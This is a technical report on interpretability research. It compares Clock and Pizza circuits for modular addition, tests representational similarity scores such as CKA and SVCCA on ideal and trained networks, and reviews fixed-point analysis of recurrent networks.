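Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics based on the differences between the formulas. One, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the first and second embeddings, averaged over many random choices of a, b and c. A Pizza's logits depend only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and the metric is 1. For a Clock that follows the product formula above exactly, the gradients point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs of a and b.

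Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer. It measures how much this logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies overall:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation at a fixed difference) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

In an ideal Pizza, the correct logit depends only on a − b, so the metric is 0. In an ideal Clock, the correct logit is 1 for every pair, so the metric is 0/0, which is undefined. A trained Clock's value therefore depends on how it deviates from the ideal, and it is high when those deviations depend little on a − b.

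| Metric | Ideal Pizza | Model A | Ideal Clock | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 0% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | undefined | 0.85 |

Model A is close to an ideal Pizza on both metrics. Model B is clearly not a Pizza, but it is not a perfect Clock either. With its distance irrelevance of 0.85, the difference a − b could account for up to 28% of the variance in the correct logit (1 − 0.85²).

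To examine one frequency at a time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a version that kept only one circle. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4%. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b and reached 100% with three circles.

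Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks intermediate between Model A and Model B by mixing learned attention weights with constant ones. The attention rate is the share of learned attention, from 0 in Model A to 1 in Model B. At a width of 128, low rates gave Pizzas and high rates gave Clocks, with a clear transition. In wider networks the transition came at a higher rate. They suggest that width helps the linear layers more than attention, since a head's attention weight is a single number at any width. After several attempts, they also found a Pizza with fully learned attention in a network of width 1,024.

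A network's architecture does not fully determine whether it learns a Clock or a Pizza. Near the transition between the two, an experimenter could look for Clocks and Pizzas with the same width and attention rate, so that a similarity score could not separate them by architecture. But many networks would be unsuitable. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has worked out their algorithms in the same detail. Some networks may also be hybrids, with a Clock at one frequency and a Pizza at another.

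The labels from the two metrics also depend on thresholds. Zhong and colleagues give 0.4 as the border between typical Pizza and Clock values of distance irrelevance, but they draw the transition in their experiments at 0.6. They treat low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence for a Pizza, and high gradient symmetricity as ruling out a Clock, when the metrics disagree.

Each metric checks a single network against a formula for modular addition, so neither can serve as a general similarity score for, say, networks that classify photographs. Here they are useful as labels. Neither uses the hidden activations directly, so a similarity score computed from those activations can be checked against them. This test is easier to pass than the one with sorting and counting programs, because Clocks and Pizzas choose the same answers but assign them different logits, and a score could separate them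 by detecting differences in the final output.

### Linear CKA on ideal circuits

The formulas are exact enough to calculate similarity scores by hand. The values below were calculated for this report from the ideal circuits, over all p² input pairs with p odd, and do not come from a published experiment.

After a Clock adds the angles, its representation matrix for one frequency has two columns, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). Each column has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the two are uncorrelated. Waves of different frequencies are also uncorrelated over a full set of inputs. The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is therefore 0 for two Clocks with different frequencies, and so is the CKA score.

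Now let both Clocks have K equally strong frequencies, of which they share m. After division by the number of inputs, each shared frequency adds 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 to ‖YᵀX‖². The denominator is the product of ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖, which both equal √(K/2), so

CKA = (m/2) / (K/2) = m/K.

If two networks with p = 113 each chose five of the 56 frequencies at random, they would share none about 61% of the time, and their average CKA would be 5/56, or 0.09. The score is even less predictable when the frequencies differ in strength. Suppose two Clocks each have one frequency with a variance of 4 and another with a variance of 1. Their CKA is 16/17, or 0.94, if they share only the strong frequency, and 1/17, or 0.06, if they share only the weak one.

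CKA between a Clock and a Pizza with the same frequency depends on the layer. Before the MLP, the ideal Clock already holds the summed angle, while the Pizza holds the average of the two embeddings, which is the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b. For any fixed a, the Clock's code goes round the whole circle as b varies, so it is uncorrelated with the part that depends only on a. The same argument applies to b, so CKA at this layer is 0.

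After the MLP, both circuits hold the same wave in a + b, but the Pizza multiplies it by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Over all pairs this factor has a mean of about 2/π and a mean square of 1/2. The factor is independent of a + b when p is odd, which gives

CKA = (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

The other three scores order the pairs in the same way:

| Pair of ideal circuits | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance (norm 1) | Linear predictivity, R² | SVCCA |
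|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Clocks, same frequency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two Clocks, four of five frequencies shared | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two Clocks, different frequencies | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock and Pizza, same frequency, before the MLP | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock and Pizza, same frequency, after the MLP | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

All four scores fail the two-sided test after the MLP. They show a Clock and a Pizza with the same frequencies as more similar than two Clocks that differ in one of five frequencies. In the earlier example of two sorting networks, linear predictivity succeeded where CKA failed because a linear map could undo the change of scale. It fails here because no linear map can turn a wave of one frequency into a wave of another.

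The CKA of 0 before the MLP depends on where the Clock multiplies. Zhong and colleagues place the multiplication in the attention layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues attribute it to attention and the MLP together. If a trained Clock finishes the multiplication in its MLP, its activations before the MLP would still contain some of the separate waves in a and b, and their CKA with a Pizza's could be well above 0. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock and the Pizza are the same circuit.

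The Clock formula explains 81% of the variance even in an ideal Pizza, so the 75% it explained in Model A is not evidence that Model A was partly a Clock. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the formula explained 93% to 98% of the variance, which is too high for an ideal Pizza.

### Changing the frequency by relabelling the inputs

A CKA of 0 between two Clocks with different frequencies is a mistake if frequency is an implementation detail rather than part of the algorithm. There is good reason to treat it as one, because renaming the numbers can change it.

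Multiplying every input by 7 modulo 59 before passing it to the network changes a Clock with p = 59 and frequency 17 into one with frequency 1. The angle for a becomes 2π × 17 × 7a/59, which is the same angle as 2πa/59 because 17 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. For the inputs 3 and 5, the network receives 21 and 35 and returns 56. Multiplying the output by 17 undoes the multiplication by 7, and 56 × 17 = 952 leaves a remainder of 8, the correct answer.

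Reordering the rows of the network's embedding and its outputs builds this renaming into the network without changing any other weight. The original and reordered networks perform the same operations on the same set of vectors. Yet linear CKA between them is 0, because the same input pair now produces a different vector from that set. When p is prime, multiplying by a suitable number turns any frequency into any other.

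In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use this relabelling to compare individual neurons. After they convert each neuron's frequency to 1, neurons from a Clock, a Pizza and an ordinary MLP have similar response curves.

Multiplication by a number r is a symmetry of the task, because ra + rb = r(a + b). It should not affect a fair score, just as the order of the neurons does not. Adding a constant to the inputs is also a symmetry, but it only rotates the circle, which leaves CKA unchanged. To account for multiplication, we can relabel the second network's inputs by every possible r and keep the highest score. Two single-frequency Clocks then always score 1, while a Clock and a Pizza still score 0 before the MLP and 0.81 after it. With this correction, CKA passes the two-sided test on ideal circuits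 with one frequency.

Networks with several frequencies are harder to align, because relabelling multiplies all of them by the same r. With p = 59, multiplying by 20 turns frequencies 3 and 6 into 1 and 2. But no multiplier turns 1 and 2 into 1 and 3, so two Clocks with these pairs of frequencies score at most 0.5. For two random sets of five frequencies with p = 113, a rough count suggests that the best multiplier usually matches only two, which gives a CKA of 0.4. A Clock and a Pizza with identical frequencies would score higher, at 0.81.

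Relabelling each frequency separately would remove this problem, but the experimenter would first have to sort the neurons by frequency, which is a large part of the reverse engineering. Separate relabelling would also discard relationships between frequencies that may be part of the algorithm. A Pizza's partner circle covers the main circle's weak pairs only because it has exactly twice the frequency. Separate multipliers would break this ratio, which a common multiplier preserves.

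The correction also requires knowing the task's symmetries, meaning the relabellings that leave the task unchanged. These follow from arithmetic for modular addition, but nobody has a complete list of them for most tasks on which researchers compare networks, such as recognising objects.

### Published comparisons

No published study appears to have computed CKA, Procrustes distance or a similar score between networks labelled as Clocks and networks labelled as Pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that researchers have done relatively little to compare representations systematically on this task. They compare representations using other statistics, such as where each neuron responds most strongly and how many holes the set of activations has.

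The closest published result compares networks on only one side of the divide between Clock and Pizza. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31 to find out how the training method affects how many neurons take part in the computation. One method rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received an equally large learning signal. This raised the effective number of neurons from about 154 to 254 out of 256.

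To check that the algorithm had stayed the same, they computed linear CKA between first-hidden-layer activations:

| Networks compared | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Two standard networks, different seeds | 0.57 |
| One standard, one equalised | 0.69 |
| Two equalised networks, different seeds | 0.74 |

Networks trained with eight other optimisers had CKA scores of 0.52 to 0.66 with the standard networks. Sager and colleagues conclude that networks trained with different methods are about as similar as networks trained from different seeds, and take this as one sign that the networks share an algorithm.

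The number of frequencies offers a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. With p = 31 there are only 15 frequencies. A standard network needed about 7 of them to keep 95% of its accuracy, and an equalised network about 10. If each network used that many random frequencies at equal strength, the expected CKA would be 7/15 = 0.47 between two standard networks, 10/15 = 0.67 between two equalised ones, and √(7 × 10)/15 = 0.56 between one of each. The measured values are higher but rank in the same order. The ideal formula is only a rough guide to this layer, because ReLU adds further waves and weaker frequencies contribute too. Still, networks with the same algorithm would probably score much lower at p = 113 if they relied on five frequencies out of 56.

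The CKA values also do little to distinguish Clock from Pizza, since a Pizza with similar frequencies might have scored just as high. Sager and colleagues used other checks to rule out Pizza. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in all networks in the main comparison. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula increased the explained variance in the logits by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for logits generated from an ideal Pizza.

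"Clock" is only an approximate label for these networks. The Clock formula explained 57% of the variance in the standard networks' logits and 42% in the equalised ones, although the fitted formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly. The networks also receive the two inputs side by side instead of adding their embeddings. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with this arrangement tend to have very high distance irrelevance and logit patterns similar but not identical to a Clock's. They left the question of what algorithm these networks use for later work.

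A direct test would need few resources because Zhong and colleagues have released their code and trained models, including examples of both circuits. An experimenter could use the two metrics to label networks of the same architecture, then compute each similarity score before and after the MLP, with and without relabelling. Recording which frequencies each network uses would show whether a low score reflects a different circuit or only different frequencies.

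## Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms

Researchers disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues found Clocks mostly in transformers with learned attention and Pizzas mostly in transformers with constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both kinds of transformer carry out the same algorithm. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, an earlier version of their work, called the circuits themselves equivalent. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, a similarity score that groups a trained Clock with a trained Pizza is correct.

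### Simple neurons

The argument concerns pre-activations, the values that reach the MLP's hidden neurons before ReLU. A simple neuron is one whose pre-activation is a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β).

The phases α and β determine where the two waves peak. With α = −3w and β = −5w, for example, the neuron responds most strongly to the pair (3, 5).

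Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove what a group of simple neurons with one frequency can represent. They assume that α and β have the same distribution across neurons, which is plausible because a + b = b + a. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, then

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos α − (sin wa + sin wb) sin α.

Every neuron is then a mixture of the same two numbers, the coordinates of E(a) + E(b). Over all input pairs, these sums fill a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the neurons mix the four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give one point on each of two circles, and all such pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

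The ideal Clock code, a circle traced by cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), cannot arise in either case. This already follows from the definition of a simple neuron, though Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues present it as a consequence of the theorem. A wave in a + b is uncorrelated with anything that depends only on a or only on b, so no mixture of simple neurons can produce it. The theorem rules out the Clock only in networks whose neurons are simple, and whether they are has to be tested by experiment.

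### Evidence from trained networks

McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons of MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, simple neurons fitted very well. When they replaced the MLPs' neurons with the fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. Transformers needed an extra wave in a + b, but only from the second layer on.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. From each model they took the neurons with one particular frequency and applied principal component analysis to the pre-activations. In both models, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the input pairs filled a disc. A Clock's representation would also have two dimensions, but every pair would lie on the rim of the disc. In a network that receives the two embeddings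 side by side, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

The result is consistent with the earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues that waves in a + b account for almost all the variance along the directions that matter for the logits. They measured those directions after ReLU, whereas the disc appears before it. Together, the findings suggest that the MLP does much of the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues attributed to attention.

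Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared four architectures across many random seeds: the two kinds of transformer, MLPs that add the embeddings, and MLPs that concatenate them. The appendices give 703 trained networks of each architecture, although the main text can be read as 703 in total. For every neuron, they recorded the input pair that activated it most. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b, while independent phases spread the peaks over all pairs. An ideal Clock neuron is equally active on every pair with the same sum, so its recorded peak would usually also lie away from a = b.

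In both kinds of transformer, the peaks lay mostly near a = b. To compare the distributions, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. Between the two kinds of transformer it was 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for each neuron's centre of activity, according to a figure caption. A table in the appendix gives slightly higher values:

| Networks compared | Peak of activity | Centre of activity |
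|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Learned attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

Either way, the two kinds of transformer are closer to each other than to anything else in the comparison, but not identical, since even the smallest difference was statistically significant. Some neurons in the learned-attention networks also combine a simple wave with a wave in a + b, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret as attention acting as a weak non-linearity. So attention contributes some multiplication, but much less than in an ideal Clock.

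For deeper networks they compared shapes using Betti numbers, which count holes. The first Betti number counts separate pieces, the second counts loops and the third counts enclosed hollows:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The activations are separate points, one for each of the 59² = 3,481 input pairs, so a computer has to estimate the number of holes. It connects points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and counts the holes that last.

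Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did this for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the adding MLPs mostly formed discs, and the concatenating MLPs formed tori. From the second layer on, the transformers and adding MLPs formed discs or circles, while the concatenating MLPs formed circles. The two kinds of transformer had nearly the same distribution of shapes at every depth. The method sometimes reported a disc at the logits too, but in every case they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

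A disc in the first layer is further evidence against the ideal Clock, which would form a circle there. But matching Betti numbers are weak evidence that two networks share an algorithm, because Betti numbers don't depend on distances or on which input pair lies where. Two networks trained on different tasks could both form discs.

### What differed in 2023

The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in gradients and logits still need an explanation. Two networks can both form a disc before ReLU but process it differently afterwards.

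Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both 2023 metrics on their own networks, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random sample of 100. The adding and concatenating MLPs scored at nearly opposite extremes on both metrics, with the transformers between them. The two kinds of transformer had overlapping scores, so neither metric could always distinguish them. They conclude that the metrics detect whether a neuron's two phases differ.

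They also state that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics, but their results do not support this. For distance irrelevance, the discrepancy between the two kinds was 0.21, compared with at least 0.71 for any other pair of architectures. But for gradient symmetricity it was 0.78, which they describe in their table as a very strong difference.

Grouping the networks by architecture also leaves the original claim partly untested. Zhong and colleagues labelled each network by its metrics and found one Pizza with fully learned attention. The overlap could therefore exist because some learned-attention networks are Pizzas, not because Clocks and Pizzas are the same algorithm. The difference may also be one of degree, since Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like logit pattern early in the training of one learned-attention network that gradually faded.

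How much the gradients matter depends on which interventions are allowed. The network receives only p different embeddings, but a gradient describes what would happen if an embedding changed slightly to a value outside this set. Attention weights can respond to such a change even if the pre-activations for actual inputs form a disc. Arbitrary small changes would reveal this difference, but interventions limited to values that arise from actual inputs might never do so.

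The two sides also define the Pizza at different places in the network. Zhong and colleagues define it by the pattern of its output rather than by the circuit that produces it. They prove that any mixture of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b. The dependence on a − b comes from adding the embeddings, whatever the later layers do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare networks mainly by the first layer's pre-activations.

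### A Pizza circuit with Clock-like logits

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the two definitions conflict. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention and worked out how the MLP doubles the angle of the averaged embeddings.

In their main network, nearly every neuron had one dominant frequency. A neuron that received its wave with phase α wrote to the logits with a phase of almost exactly 2α. The phases were spread roughly evenly round the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral over all phases:

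∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + α)) · cos(wc + 2α) dα = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The integral runs from −π to π. Each neuron acts as a thin rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's height is the product inside the integral, evaluated at that neuron's phase, and its width depends on the neuron's weights. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the Pizza formula is the same for every neuron, so it multiplies the whole sum.

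For the four frequencies of the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the error directly from the weights, without running the network on every input. This limit was 48% to 70%, so the account explains the network's behaviour better than the limit guarantees. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same dominant frequency in its input and output.

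The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, which was unexpected for a Pizza because constant attention cannot multiply the embeddings. To find out why, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. For the logits that came from the absolute values alone, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%.

They attribute the discrepancy to weaker waves in the same neurons, mostly at twice the dominant frequency. Like the partner circles that Zhong and colleagues found, these waves add a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits, which makes the logits depend less on a − b.

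A short calculation shows that such waves can be enough. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is the sum of a constant, the term 0.42 · cos(w(a − b)), and smaller terms. If the secondary waves contribute −0.42 · cos(w(a − b)), only the constant and the smaller terms remain. The Clock formula then explains 99% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula 82%, close to the values that Yip and colleagues measured.

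A network can therefore add its embeddings, double the angle with absolute values, as a Pizza does, and still produce the logits of a Clock. This makes distance irrelevance a less reliable label, because a high value may only mean that the secondary waves are strong. It also supports Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' view that the logit pattern is not enough to tell how a network combines its inputs.

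### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues had already proposed a description that covers both circuits. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us work out a sum modulo 15, for example, from its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. The sum 11 + 9 = 20 leaves a remainder of 2 modulo 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. It leaves a remainder of 0 modulo 5, so the answer is also 0, 5 or 10, and must therefore be 5.

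Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. With p = 59 and frequency 17, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, and an approximate coset around 8 might be 53, 1, 8, 15 and 22. McCracken and colleagues prove that a simple neuron in the first layer is active only when the answer lies in a certain approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and all the neurons together single out the answer.

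They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that m random frequencies contribute equally to the logits. The correct answer then leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough. A modulus of 5,900 needs only eight, because the number required grows with the logarithm of n. The number of frequencies in trained Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs also grew roughly logarithmically. With n = 66, which has smaller factors, all architectures tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

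These results support a common description of Clock and Pizza but do not show that they are the same circuit. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and call the two circuits very different ways of computing the algorithm's features. Calling the networks the same is correct when they are described by their approximate cosets, but may be wrong when they are described by how they combine the two embeddings. Sager and colleagues still treated Clock and Pizza as alternatives to distinguish in 2026.

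### A revised label for group multiplication

Researchers have also changed which algorithm they attribute to networks trained on group multiplication, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining two reorderings of a list into one. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn all such tasks by a single method, which represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. One example of a coset is the set of all reorderings that move the first item to third place. Wu and colleagues (2024) then sought a unified account of these networks.

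McCracken and colleagues are not neutral, because their own theory predicts cosets. Still, the case shows that researchers can revise the label for a network's algorithm without any change to the network. Anyone who tested a similarity score against the 2023 label would have to reconsider which results counted as errors.

### Disc against torus

For ideal Clock and Pizza circuits with the same frequency, linear CKA before the MLP is 0. If trained Clocks form discs, CKA should be close to 1. Without agreement on whether Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm, neither a high nor a low score can count as a success.

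Disc and torus are a better-supported pair, because both follow from the theorem and both appeared in trained networks. They also store different information. The pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) have the same position on the disc but different positions on the torus. No rule for reading the activations could recover the input a from a perfect disc, so this difference does not depend on the choice of alignments.

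The scores follow from the formulas. Over all input pairs, the torus has four uncorrelated columns with variance 1/2, and the disc has two uncorrelated columns with variance 1. Call the torus matrix X and the disc matrix Y. After division by the number of inputs,

- ‖XᵀX‖ = √(4 × (1/2)²) = 1
- ‖YᵀY‖ = √(1² + 1²) = √2
- ‖YᵀX‖² = 4 × (1/2)² = 1
- CKA = 1 / (1 × √2) ≈ 0.71.

The torus predicts the disc perfectly, because adding the torus's columns in pairs gives the disc. The disc predicts only half of the torus's variance. The scores are the same for the neurons themselves if their phases are spread evenly.

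| Pair, before ReLU | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance (norm 1) | Linear predictivity, R² | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs, same frequency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disc and torus, same frequency | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1 from the torus, 0.5 from the disc | 1 |
| Two discs, three of five frequencies shared | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two discs, different frequencies | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

SVCCA cannot distinguish a disc from a torus because it averages over only as many directions as the smaller representation has dimensions. Linear predictivity separates them only when predicting the torus from the disc, so averaging the scores for both directions would hide part of the difference. CKA and Procrustes distance detect the difference but score it as smaller than changing two of five frequencies. As with Clocks, relabelling the inputs reliably fixes this only for networks with one frequency.

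Trained networks may also fall between the two shapes. If r is the average cosine of the difference between a neuron's two phases, the CKA between a disc and such a network is

(1 + r) / √((1 + r)² + (1 − r)²),

and the disc explains a share (1 + r)/2 of the network's variance. The formulas assume evenly spread phases and differences that are equally likely in either direction. For r = 0.5, CKA is 0.95 and the share is 0.75. The theorem's exact disc requires r = 1, so an experimenter would need a threshold for calling a network a disc. The published Clock and Pizza, with over 99% of the variance in two components, would pass a strict one, since they correspond to r above 0.98.

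A test that compares disc and torus networks would also have to separate the effect of shape from that of architecture. In the experiments by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, MLPs that concatenate the embeddings formed tori, while networks that add or average them formed discs. One remedy is to use only concatenating MLPs and force half of them to apply the same first-layer weights to both embeddings. Those networks would form discs, because applying the same weights to both embeddings is equivalent to adding them first.

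Even then, the label "different" would be correct only at some levels of description. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all four architectures approximate a single map from the torus to the circle and differ only in the intermediate steps. If we describe the networks by that map, disc and torus are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, and SVCCA's perfect score would be correct.

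## Recurrent networks with mapped fixed points

Researchers reverse-engineer recurrent networks by mapping their fixed points, where the internal state stops changing, and how the state moves nearby. On three simple tasks, these maps looked very similar across architectures, even though the architectures differed when compared with SVCCA and CKA. Later studies found tasks on which the maps also differ.

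### Fixed points and slow points

The state h is a list of numbers, one per neuron. At step t the network combines the previous state with the new input x:

h(t) = F(h(t − 1), x(t)).

In the simplest design, the vanilla network, F computes weighted sums of the old state and the input, then applies a function such as tanh, which maps each sum to a value between −1 and 1. A fixed point for a constant input x is a state h\* with F(h\*, x) = h\*.

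Running a network until it stops finds only the fixed points that attract the state. To find the others as well, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, minimise the speed of the state. For a network that updates in steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²,

which is zero only at a fixed point. An optimiser lowers q from a given starting state, and researchers repeat the search from many states that the network visited during its task. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), for example, used 10,000 starting states, because q generally has many local minima. If the search ends where q is small but not zero, it has found a slow point, where the state may drift too little to matter within the length of the task.

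Near a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the network:

h(t) ≈ h\* + J (h(t − 1) − h\*).

The matrix J describes how strongly each neuron's next value responds to a small change in each neuron's current value. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which J only rescales a displacement, and the corresponding eigenvalues are the scaling factors. A displacement along an eigenvector dies away if the eigenvalue's magnitude is less than 1, grows if it is greater than 1, and persists if it equals 1. Pairs of complex eigenvalues correspond to rotation. A fixed point is stable if every displacement dies away, and a saddle if some grow and others die away.

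The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear rule matches the network's qualitative behavior close to a fixed point, provided no eigenvalue lies on the border between growth and decay. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes that borderline cases have not caused major problems in practice. But they matter for networks that store a continuous quantity along a line of fixed points, because the eigenvalue along that line is exactly 1.

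### A one-bit memory

Two neurons are enough to remember whether the last input pulse was +1 or −1:

h₁ ← tanh(1.25h₁ + 0.75h₂ + 3x)

h₂ ← tanh(0.75h₁ + 1.25h₂ + 3x).

The input x is 0 except during a pulse, which lasts one step. Without a pulse, the network has exactly three fixed points:

| Fixed point | Eigenvalue when both neurons move together | Eigenvalue when they move apart | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
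| (0.96, 0.96) | 0.17 | 0.04 | stable, stores +1 |
| (−0.96, −0.96) | 0.17 | 0.04 | stable, stores −1 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | saddle |

When the network stores −1, a pulse of +1 makes both neurons jump to 0.80, then move to 0.92 and 0.95 and settle at 0.96. A pulse of 0.6 takes them only to −0.11, and they fall back to −0.96. A pulse of 0.7 takes them to 0.18, just past the saddle, which lies on the boundary between the two memories, and they climb to 0.96.

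Minimising q is useful because it can find saddles that the running network moves away from. From (0.3, 0.3), the network moves to the stable point at (0.96, 0.96), while gradient descent on q leads to the saddle.

### Three bits and eight memories

In the three-bit version, often called the flip-flop task, each of three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 neurons to do this, searched for fixed points from 600 starting states, and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions each.

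To test whether the network used a saddle, the researchers varied the strength of a pulse that should flip one bit. As the pulse got stronger, the state came closer to the saddle and eventually crossed to the other memory, as in the two-neuron example. Nobody had designed these saddles, and some pairs of memories had more than one between them.

Fixed points can also explain sustained oscillations. Sussillo and Barak trained a second network, with 200 neurons, to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two slightly unstable directions in which the state spirals outwards. The linear rule's rotation speed closely matched the target frequency, even though the state travelled far from the fixed point.

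### Thousands of networks on three tasks

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, is the founding comparison between such maps and similarity scores. The researchers used three tasks:

- **Three-bit memory**, over 100 steps.
- **Sine wave generation**, with a constant input that sets the frequency.
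- **Context-dependent integration**, in which the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and must report the running total of whichever one a context signal selects.

They trained four architectures: vanilla networks and three gated designs (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), which learn how much of the old state to keep at each step. They trained each architecture with tanh and with ReLU activations, at three widths and four strengths of weight penalty. With 30 random seeds for each of the 96 configurations, this made 2,880 networks per task. LSTMs with ReLU did not train well on the sine task, so they left those out. All the networks they analysed had low error.

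They computed SVCCA with a cutoff of about 95% of the variance and took one minus the score as the distance between two networks. They then drew maps that place similar networks close together. CKA gave similar groupings.

To compare fixed points in the memory task, each network was turned into a graph. Each node is a fixed point, and the link from one node to another gives the probability that a state starting just beside the first ends up at the second. These probabilities were estimated from 100 starts per fixed point, and the resulting tables were compared between networks to measure how much they differed. For integration, the graph links neighbouring fixed points along the line that stores the total.

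| Task | SVCCA distances | Fixed-point topology | Linearised dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | grouped by architecture and activation function | no clear grouping | eight stable points, with saddles between them |
| Sine wave | grouped by architecture and activation function | no clear grouping | one slightly unstable rotation per frequency, with small differences between architectures |
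| Integration | grouped by architecture and activation function | grouped by activation function, only weakly by architecture | one direction stores the total in vanilla networks, several do in gated ones |

Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the activations depends on the architecture, but the underlying computation often appears universal. They present the groupings mainly as maps and don't give typical similarity scores for pairs of networks within and between groups.

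They also compared trained vanilla networks with untrained ones on the integration inputs. In one example, a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with untrained tanh and ReLU networks than with a trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks. This is stronger evidence against SVCCA than the grouping by architecture, because an untrained network does not do the task and no choice of level could justify giving it the same label as a trained one.

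### What the shared maps establish

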